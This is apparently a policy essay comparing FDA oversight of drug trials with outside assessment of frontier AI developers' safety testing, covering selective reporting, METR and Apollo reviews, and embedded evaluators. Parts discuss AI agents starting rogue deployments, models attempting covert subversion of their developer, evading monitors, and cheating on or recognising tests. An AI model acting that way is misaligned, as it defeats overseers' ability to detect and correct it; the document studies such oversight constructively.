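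The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, attribute most unreported results to missed deadlines and staff turnover, and some to the collapse of the original sponsor. The smallest sponsors' poor reporting record supports this explanation, though it does not rule out concealment in particular trials.

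Enforcement has been light. On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily. Wicks and Clissold count 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on penalties lists no fine for any of the eight. The law allows large fines. *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, from the Bennett Institute at Oxford, gives an older maximum of $11,569 a day, or about $4.2 million for a year's delay. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA has also turned down a petition to start fining sponsors, citing its discretion.

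Sponsors submit records to the FDA because they cannot sell the drug otherwise, but a sponsor that does not report to the public register usually faces no penalty. A register for AI tests would have the same weakness if it relied on developers' goodwill.

### Tests that leave no trace outside the company

AI developers can run a capability test without permission, and no hospital, ethics committee or volunteer knows about it. A drug sponsor can run only a few phase 3 trials because each needs hundreds of patients, whereas an automated test of hacking skill needs computing time and a few staff, and the developer can repeat it on the next checkpoint the same day. The developer then chooses which tests to include in the system card.

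Selective reporting would favor low scores, the opposite of the pattern in Turner's trials, because a high score is the awkward result for a developer. Brundage and colleagues point out that the public can rarely tell from available information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. When developers give outsiders more information, they do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are seldom public.

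None of this proves that developers hide results. They have good reasons to drop some tests, such as faulty scoring or nearly full marks for every recent model. But nobody could repeat Turner's comparison for system cards, because no outside body holds the complete set of results.

Suppose a developer runs 12 tests for one dangerous capability and reports eight, none of which raised an alarm. As in the earlier example, the checker starts with a 20% estimate that the model has the capability. Each test independently catches a capable model 40% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 5% of the time.

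If the checker believes the developer ran only eight tests, the result is very reassuring. A capable model would pass all eight about 1.7% of the time and a harmless one about 66% of the time, so the estimated probability that the model is capable falls from 20% to 0.6%.

Now suppose the checker learns that there were 12 tests and suspects that the developer published only the eight lowest scores. A capable model would pass at least eight of the 12 about 44% of the time, and a harmless one would almost always do so. The estimated chance that the model is capable is now about 10%, roughly 16 times as high as before, although the published scores have not changed.

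If the checker then obtains the four missing results, the estimate depends on how many of them raised an alarm:

| Alarms among the four unreported tests | Chance that the model is capable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 96% |

Real tests from one team share blind spots, so each extra result would add less evidence than it does in this example. A bare list of tests would still be useful, because a checker who knew only that four results were missing would stop relying on the 0.6% and ask for them.

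### What a developer could hand over

One existing remedy is STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It lists what developers should report, including how testers elicited the model's ability, how they scored the answers and how well human experts did. A standard like this makes a published test much easier to judge, and would have helped with the uneven reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mentioned earlier. It does little about tests that developers leave out of their reports.

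Registration would address that, but it would need changes to suit AI testing. AI teams may run the same test on dozens of checkpoints while they look for faults, and a separate public entry for each run would make the important ones hard to find. One entry could instead cover a whole round of testing. It would name the claim under test, the checkpoint, the set of tasks and the start date, and an automatic log would record every run. Developers would file the entry before the first run and later add the result or the reason for abandoning the test.

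A developer could get around registration by trying the tests privately first and registering only those that produce low scores. Drug sponsors can't easily do this because they must notify the FDA early. To prevent it, an AI developer would have to disclose every dangerous capability test it ran on a model it releases, including tests on earlier checkpoints. Registration would work for AI if it came with that duty and some penalty for omissions.

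Full transcripts, the word-for-word records of what a model wrote and did during a test, are the closest equivalent to patient-level data. With the transcripts and the scoring code, a checker can find correct answers that the software marked wrong, refusals that testers counted as inability, and attempts that ended because a tool crashed. They can also compare different ways of scoring cheating, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is impossible with a single published figure.

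Developers who sign the EU's code of practice agree to give the European Commission's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request. Five samples are enough to see what a test looks like but not to check the scoring. If the scoring software had marked 5% of the answers wrongly, five samples would include at least one of those errors only 23% of the time. The office would need about 60 samples for a 95% chance of including one.

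### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In spring 2026 METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, the closest AI has come to an FDA file review. The section argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development (R&D) in any field was very low. Anthropic based this argument mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, because the model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work.

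METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists what Anthropic shared: the survey questions, details of how Anthropic had followed up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. METR also had answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. It saw far more than the public did but less than an FDA statistician would, because it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

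The survey had a serious weakness that was visible from its questions alone. Staff had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffold. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 49%. METR also thought the wording might nudge staff towards low answers, because one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

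Five of the 16 participants had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so its original review objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. A drug sponsor would face similar objections if it called back only the patients who had reported side effects and asked whether they were sure. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five.

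METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found too little evidence in the report to support it. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, months after release, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. An FDA reviewer has less evidence from use after release, because the agency reviews a new drug before it is sold.

The review began on 6 March. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two final versions on 27 April. In the first version, METR judged the report as it stood. In the second, it assumed that Anthropic would correct the report by disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements in the question, and it withdrew two objections on that basis. It kept its criticisms of the survey's design and recommended a larger sample, neutral wording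 and an answer option such as "<1% chance".

Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review, but it had the right to block publication. METR says that in future it wants companies to be able to redact sensitive details but not block a review. The FDA can publish its reviewers' reports without the sponsor's consent. This safeguard can be applied to AI unchanged if reviewers can also publish without the developer's consent.

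### When the records are dangerous

Names and addresses are the most sensitive part of a patient's record, and a sponsor can replace them with code numbers because they aren't needed to judge whether the drug worked. A transcript from a test of an AI model's weapons capabilities is harder to redact because the sensitive text may be the evidence itself. If a model wrote a method for making a toxin, a grader has to read the method to judge whether it would work.

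Transcripts can also reveal trade secrets, such as the developer's scaffold or the model's written reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own model. Publishing the test questions would spoil them, since later models might learn the answers in training. The FDA offers a precedent for handling trade secrets. It already reads confidential manufacturing methods and keeps them out of its public reports. Access to dangerous knowledge needs tighter control, even among the checker's own staff.

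One answer is a restricted data room, a locked room or computer where checkers can read and analyse records but not copy them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share at all. That would be a poor substitute here, because a summary can omit the very error the checker is looking for. With a data room, the submission of raw data transfers if changed. The records could be divided up like this:

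| Record | Use to the checker | Access |
|---|---|---|
| List of all tests, with dates and outcomes | Shows what is missing | Public |
| Transcripts on harmless tasks | Allows full rescoring | Copy sent to the checker |
| Test questions and scoring code | Exposes faulty marking | Copy under a confidentiality agreement |
| Scaffold, prompts and the log of the search | Shows how hard the testers tried | Data room |
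| Transcripts on weapons | Lets experts judge whether a method would work | Data room, for vetted experts only |

The public still has to trust the checker about material it can't see. A redaction statement helps if it gives the reason for each removal and includes a judgment, by someone who has the full text, of whether the removal matters. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) did this for a report on whether Opus 4.6 might act on its own to undermine safety work or cause other serious harm. METR asked how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the removals balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report.

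Anthropic had made five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR agreed that publishing the passages would do the company some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. But it thought Anthropic could release part of one passage with little harm, and noted that another contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property.

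METR used a shorter version in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed four companies. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions unless the report said otherwise. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control.

These statements cover what a company removes from a report, but not evidence it never included. During the sabotage review, Anthropic told METR privately about methodological problems in its test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete a hidden task unnoticed, and said the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undetected errors in other experiments. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published this or its other private disclosures.

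A redaction statement should therefore also cover the list of tests. The checker would confirm that it had seen the results of all 12 tests in the example above, explain why the developer left four out of its card, and state whether those four change the conclusion. If the developer wrote the list, the checker would also have to compare it with the logs of the computers that ran the tests.

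## Inspect where the tests were run

Even if a developer gives a checker every transcript and a full list of tests, the checker is still reading files the developer prepared. To find out whether they are accurate, someone has to compare them with the original records in the place where the tests ran. The FDA does this for drugs by sending inspectors to clinics.

### What an inspector does at a clinic

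A large trial may run at 200 clinics, which regulators call sites. The doctor in charge of each site is called the clinical investigator. Staff write down what happens to each patient in ordinary medical records, then copy the relevant parts into the trial's database, which the sponsor later submits. Inspectors check whether the database matches the medical records.

The FDA chooses which trial sites to inspect while it reviews the application. The sponsor supplies a table showing, for each site, how many patients enrolled, how many dropped out, how often staff departed from the protocol and how well the drug worked. Agency staff look for sites that enrolled many patients, because an error there affects the trial's results more, and for sites whose results differ from the others'. They also consider complaints, past violations and the investigator's financial ties to the sponsor.

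Inspectors usually call a few days ahead, though they can arrive unannounced if they suspect fraud. They show their credentials, hand over a written notice and ask who did which parts of the trial. They then compare the sponsor's data with source records such as hospital charts, laboratory printouts and heart traces. If the database lists a blood pressure of 128 for patient 17 on 4 March, they look for that reading in the chart and may check the appointment book to see whether the patient came in that day. They also check that patients signed consent forms before treatment, look for side effects missing from the database, and count the pills that the clinic received, gave out and got back.

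Before leaving, the inspector lists any significant violations on Form 483 and discusses them with the investigator. If the investigator replies within 15 working days, the FDA considers the reply before deciding whether to send a warning letter. The agency then gives the inspection one of three grades. "No action indicated" means that the inspector found nothing important. "Voluntary action indicated" covers violations that the clinic can correct by itself, and "official action indicated" covers violations serious enough for the FDA to take action.

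After a serious finding, reviewers can drop the site's patients and repeat the analysis, which can change the result. The FDA found falsified records at a Chinese site in a large trial of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. Without that site's patients, the trial no longer showed a statistically significant reduction in deaths, according to Charles Seife, a journalist who studied the agency's inspection files. The FDA can also disqualify an investigator who repeatedly or deliberately broke the rules or submitted false data, though the investigator can first explain and ask for a hearing. Disqualified investigators can't receive experimental drugs, which ends their work on drug trials.

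### What inspections catch and miss

The FDA inspects few trial sites. In 2007 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. When inspectors recommended the most serious grade, headquarters lowered it 68% of the time. In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA carried out 644 inspections at trial sites and gave about 2% of them the most serious grade. It inspects a larger share of sites in trials that support an important approval. For example, it visited nine of the 153 sites in Pfizer's main Covid vaccine trial, or about 6%, before licensing the vaccine.

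Choosing sites carefully can make up for some of this. In 2002 the FDA was reviewing a trial of Ketek, an antibiotic, with about 24,000 patients at more than 1,800 sites. It inspected the site that had enrolled the most patients, a clinic in Gadsden, Alabama, where the doctor had signed up more than 400 people, roughly one in every hundred residents. The inspector found that the doctor had invented patients' data, and she later went to prison. Inspections of other large sites in the trial also found serious violations. A random sample of ten sites would almost certainly have missed her clinic.

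FDA inspectors confirmed fraud at Cetero Research in 2010, but only after someone who worked there complained. The company's laboratory in Houston measured drug levels in blood samples for many drug companies, and its staff falsified records between 2005 and 2009. In at least 1,900 instances, the technicians named in the records were not at the laboratory when they supposedly did the work. The FDA told drug companies that they might have to repeat the tests. The news organisation ProPublica later reported that the agency had approved about 100 drugs based at least partly on the laboratory's work.

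Outsiders could see that the Alabama clinic's enrolment was implausible. At Cetero, however, the false records agreed with the false results, so comparing them would have turned up few discrepancies. Inspectors who look for mismatches will therefore find careless fraud more easily than careful fraud.

Doctors may never hear of the problems inspectors find. Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, identified 57 published trials in which the FDA had found serious violations at a site, including false information in 22 of them. Only three of the 78 journal articles from these trials mentioned the problems. Seife could identify only some of the affected trials because the FDA blacks out much of its inspection paperwork. A public assessment of an AI developer should therefore say what the assessors found wrong, even if the developer has since fixed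 it.

### Two hundred clinics and one laboratory

Suppose one of a trial's 200 sites invented its data, and the FDA picks sites to inspect at random. If it inspects 1% of them, or two sites, it has a 1% chance of visiting the one with invented data. If it inspects 10%, the chance is 10%. If an inspector would recognise the fraud only half the time, the chances of catching it fall to 0.5% and 5%.

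Random visits do better when problems are common. If ten of the 200 sites were bad, two visits would include at least one of them about 10% of the time. For 20 visits, the chance is

1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191) = 0.66

When only one site is bad, good targeting helps more than extra visits. If the sponsor's table lets the FDA narrow the search to 20 suspicious sites that include the bad one, ten visits have a 50% chance of reaching it, compared with 5% for ten visits chosen at random from all the sites.

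Drug regulators can tolerate these odds because a single site usually matters little. Suppose a useless drug is on trial at 200 equal sites, and one site falsely reports that every patient on the drug recovered and no patient on placebo did. This would raise the drug's average benefit by only half a percentage point. That could change the conclusion in a close case, such as whether apixaban reduced deaths, but usually would not.

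An AI developer that runs its own tests is like a trial with a single site. An inspector can't visit the wrong site, so the arithmetic above no longer matters. But there are no other sites whose data could offset bad results. The same staff, computers and scoring code may produce every result, and one fault in the code can spoil them all. The inspector also can't compare each site with the rest, which is the FDA's best way of spotting trouble. Cetero is a closer match than an ordinary clinic because so many companies' results came from one laboratory.

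Checkers would therefore look for errors within the developer's own site. If a developer's software had scored 30 of 3,000 transcripts wrongly, a checker who rescored 300 at random would find at least one error about 96% of the time. That is a much better chance than an inspector has of finding one bad clinic, and rescoring costs less than a trip.

But the checker can't sample a transcript that the developer left out. To detect the omission, the checker needs a record made for another purpose, just as a drug inspector uses an appointment book. The developer's computing logs would work because every test run uses processor time, but the checker probably needs access to the developer's own systems to read them in full.

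### Who has been let in

METR ran the first assessment of several companies at once, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and shared private information about the model's abilities and how staff used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust.

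METR sent the companies the public report a week before publication, but only as a courtesy. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have left the pilot without METR disclosing that it had taken part. If a fifth company had joined and left, readers would not know. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the process, but it stands by its conclusions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

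After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outsiders work inside their companies. Negotiations were difficult. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a Reuters report that both companies, fearing leaks of trade secrets, had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

On 15 October, Anthropic gave offices and company computers to six METR staff, along with internal access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague in the same field. The six can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic worries that the design could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors,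 according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Other METR researchers can't see the six's work, even if they work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. This fixes the main problem with METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which was that Anthropic could have blocked the reviews.

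OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and the terms for Apollo Research are the most detailed. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Apollo can also see reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and send questions to intermediate checkpoints. But its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

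The other three have different jobs, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises. Together with Anthropic's agreements, the arrangements looked like this at the end of November 2026:

| Assessor and company | What it may see or do | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and staff, with three kinds of information off limits | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
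| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Unclear | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, at Anthropic | Capability tests, attacks on safeguards, and checks that models behave as intended | Anthropic | More limited rights than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and approved staff, for four months | Unclear | Apollo, after OpenAI's redactions |
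| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a separate test of its monitoring | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | METR, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce, an AI research organisation, at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after further training, to find gaps | Unclear | Transluce, after OpenAI's redactions |
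| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, at OpenAI | Model internals during training, to monitor and fix faults | Unclear | Goodfire will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire's job looks more like consulting than inspection. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. METR's work at OpenAI is limited to one training run, but within that run it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments.

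Critics of the OpenAI programme mostly object to its limits. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts this with Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to the most sensitive tools and models relevant to the safety claims under review.

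Anthropic's arrangement drew more praise, but it is small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the scheme to regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

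### What an inspector can do that an assessor cannot

US law allows FDA inspectors to enter trial sites at reasonable times without an invitation. Refusing them entry or access to required records is a crime that can bring up to a year in prison, and an investigator who refuses also risks disqualification. The law doesn't apply to clinics abroad in the same way, but the FDA can disregard a foreign trial if it can't check the data on site, so a sponsor that wants approval has a strong reason to allow inspections.

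| Power | FDA inspector at a clinic | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | By law | By agreement | By agreement |
| Choice of records | Inspector chooses among the trial's records | Broad, with fixed exceptions | Within agreed claims, models and periods |
| Interviews | Inspector chooses whom to approach | Staff may speak as they would to a colleague | OpenAI approves staff, and Apollo can suggest names |
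| Response to a refusal | Prosecution, disqualification or loss of the data | Public criticism | Public statement of the limits |

Inspectors can also take samples. Laboratories that compare a generic drug with the original must keep some of the tablets they tested for at least five years so the FDA can check what the volunteers took. A saved checkpoint is a better sample than a tablet because testing doesn't use it up. A developer could keep the exact checkpoint and scaffold behind each published result, and an assessor could rerun the test. This part of inspection transfers to AI unchanged and requires little more than storage from the developer.

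Conversations with staff are harder to arrange. METR asked developers in October to allow private interviews with employees. Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

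The rule on confirmation is defensible because an employee can be wrong, but the rule on contact is a serious weakness. A worker's complaint exposed Cetero, and under terms like Apollo's, that worker's first contact with the checker would have led straight back to the laboratory's managers. The FDA takes complaints about trials from anyone and can keep the person's name confidential.

Three dismissals at OpenAI show why an employee might hesitate. On 1 October 2026, the company confirmed that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) names those two organizations as the investigators of the Hugging Face incident.

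Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes both men. The researchers' open letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

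OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a note that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' letter described, and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). An earlier statement, which appears in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm.

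Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published what the three did. The company may have had good grounds that it can't disclose, but the effect on other employees is the same either way. An employee who wants to tell an assessor about a problem knows that three colleagues lost their jobs, and that at least two of them say the company cited their dealings with outside safety groups. The employee doesn't know what the three did wrong, so can't be sure of avoiding it.

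Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy in both industries. The False Claims Act protects American employees, including those at drug companies, who report fraud against the government, and can give them a share of the money recovered. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. That list doesn't include outside evaluators, so staff who report a risk to METR may not be protected.

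Legal protection for informants would work for AI if the law treated approved assessors as official recipients of employees' reports. The assessor would need a private channel that any employee could use, and would have to check what it heard against records before publishing. Developers could still discipline staff who sent model weights or trade secrets to anyone else.

### Who should pay the checker

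METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have, however, given it access and free use of their models. METR still depends on the companies because they choose whether to give it access, and its comments on the four-company pilot suggest that this dependence matters.

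Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard, though its size might make it less dependent on any one client. Apollo Research's narrower rule removes staff with a financial interest in an organisation from the team that evaluates it.

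Drug regulators collect money from companies in a different way. Since 1992, sponsors have paid the FDA a fee with most new applications. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. Fees cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. A sponsor can't choose its reviewer or get a refund if the FDA denies approval, and the fee goes to the agency rather than to the people who decide.

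The fees come with conditions. Congress renews them every five years, after the FDA negotiates with industry over its commitments, including target dates for decisions. AI Now's complaint about budgets concerns this influence over the agency as a whole. So the fee system protects individual decisions from industry influence better than it protects the agency's general attitude. The fees also provide money that taxpayers might not. Just over two drug application fees would cover CAISI's annual budget of $10 million.

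There is good evidence from pollution control that who pays an auditor matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had chosen and paid their own environmental auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

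The experiment changed several things at once, so the payment method may explain only part of the result. Repeating a measurement of smoke is also easier than repeating a search for a dangerous ability. But the design would suit AI well. Developers would pay a fixed fee into a pool, and an independent body would use it to hire assessors, decide who goes where and send a second team to repeat some of the work. User fees would therefore work for AI with changes, which are needed mainly because AI has no agency to collect the fees. Foundation grants also keep developers' money away from assessors, but a foundation can stop funding at any time, and some AI safety donors have their own strong views or investments.

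### A visit or a desk in the building

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was a visit, while the agreements with METR and Apollo are closer to having resident inspectors. If the three investigators each worked eight hours a day for six days, they had 144 hours in total. Apollo's six people would have about 4,000 hours over four months. A visit suits investigating a past event that left records. Resident inspectors are better for AI development in general because a new checkpoint may appear at any time and the riskiest tests happen before release.

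Resident inspectors can become too friendly with the people they watch. Bank supervisors rotate their examiners partly for this reason, and an AI assessor could do the same every year or so. An assessor with few staff also has to choose between reading widely and testing deeply. A random sample of transcripts is usually enough to check test results. Checking the list of test runs requires the complete computing logs, because even one omitted run could be important.

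Apollo's agreement narrows its job to looking for evidence against four claims by OpenAI. The first is that training did not give OpenAI's models a reason for subversion, meaning covertly working against their developer. The others are that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These specific claims make it easier to see what would count as a failure than in a general review of a company's safety.

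Some of the claims are much easier to check than others. Assessors could test the claim about detectable reasoning with a positive control, by planting examples of subversive reasoning and seeing how many OpenAI's monitors catch. But the claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use covers every session. If one session in 10,000 contained an attempt, reading 1,000 random sessions would give only about a 10% chance of finding one. Apollo would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance, so it will have to rely on automated searches, and probably partly on OpenAI's own.

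Testing only stated claims also misses problems that no claim covers. An FDA inspector who comes to check blood pressure readings can still notice that the clinic has no freezer for its samples. Assessors should have some time, perhaps a fifth of the total, to follow up anything that worries them.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that an assessment can provide. At the first, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more of the company's private information and rely less on its word. The third and fourth are meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, and the fourth should be strong enough for governments to rely on in a treaty. Brundage and colleagues suggest the first level as a starting point for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal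 for the most advanced. The highest levels will need methods that nobody has yet developed.

METR's position at Anthropic probably comes closest to the second level, while Apollo's at OpenAI seems to fall between the first and second. Neither would reliably catch a company that set out to mislead its assessors, because the company controls the systems they inspect. An FDA inspector has an advantage because the clinic, not the sponsor, owns the charts, and an outside hospital or laboratory often holds a second copy.

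Site inspection can therefore work for AI companies, with some changes. Assessors can compare results with original records as they would in a clinic, but they need to stay longer, work from complete logs and be able to speak privately with any employee. They also need a right of entry, which only a law can give them. Computing logs would be more trustworthy if someone besides the developer also held a copy. Many developers rent at least some of their computers from cloud companies, whose billing records could be used to check the logs.

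## Decide who can refuse a release

Even when an assessor has a legal right of entry, a company can answer slowly, send incomplete files or argue over every request. Drug sponsors seldom treat the FDA this way, because the agency can keep their product off the market. A sponsor doesn't have to get the FDA's agreement on its trial plan, but a trial that the agency thinks is badly designed may never lead to a sale. Drug companies are less careful when approval is not at stake, as their late reporting to the public register shows.

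Congress took decades to give the FDA the power to refuse a drug's release. Under the 1906 drug law, as Carpenter and Ezell recount, the government could inspect drugs already on sale and remove bad ones, but it could not stop a new drug from going on sale. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company began selling a liquid medicine for strep throat after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of AI models, compares AI today with drugs just before that disaster. In 1938 Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required trials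 to show that a drug works.

### Why companies behave for their next approval

A company that already has a profitable drug still needs the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the newest drugs earn the most, partly because of patents, so a company's future depends on winning new approvals. A good reputation with the agency can make the next approval more likely and faster.

Suppose hiding a few side effects would bring a sponsor $100 million on average. The FDA has a 20% chance of finding out, and would then make the sponsor repeat $200 million of work. That risk costs the sponsor $40 million on average, so a sponsor with only one drug gains $60 million by hiding them. Now suppose the sponsor has five more drugs in development, worth $5 billion in total, and the FDA's distrust would cut their value by 15%. The same 20% risk then costs another $150 million, and the sponsor loses $90 million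 on average by hiding the side effects.

AI developers would probably feel this pressure more than drug companies do, because they release a new model every few months and the old ones quickly lose their appeal. At present, though, a developer that annoys its assessors risks little beyond bad publicity.

If an AI regulator could refuse a release, a weak test would also count against the developer, as it already does for a drug sponsor. Suppose the regulator refused any model unless its testers first found all 14 planted capabilities, as in the sample protocol for hacking tests. A team whose method detects 80% of such capabilities would have about a 4% chance of finding all 14. Improving the method to detect 98% would raise that chance to about 75%, so the developer would have a good reason to pay for better elicitation.

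### Whether AI meets the conditions

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that approval works for drugs because the industry has certain features, some of which regulation itself created. These are an identifiable product, identifiable firms, measurable risks, testing and development that outsiders can observe, and an industry structure that makes all of this manageable. They treat the enforcement of bans separately. Since 2024, AI has moved closer to some of these conditions and further from others.

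| Condition | How drugs meet it | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | The law defines a new drug, mainly by its molecule. | Further training and new tools can change a model that keeps its name. | Harder. New versions can appear weeks apart. |
| Identifiable firms | Patents and costly trials make sponsors easy to find. | Few companies can pay for frontier training, but many can modify a model. | Easier for the largest developers, which California now requires to publish safety plans. |
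| Measurable risk | Doctors know most of the harms to look for, and trials are large enough to count them. | Testers can measure some dangerous skills but have no record of disasters to compare them with. | Mixed. Uplift trials have improved, but models cheat on tests and recognise them. |
| Observable testing | The FDA, hospitals and outside scientists know about a trial. | A developer can test in private. | Easier at companies that have let in embedded evaluators. |
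| Observable development | Companies find it hard to develop and sell a drug in secret. | Large training runs need large data centres, but outsiders rarely see how staff use a model. | Mixed. Unreleased models can now do serious harm. |
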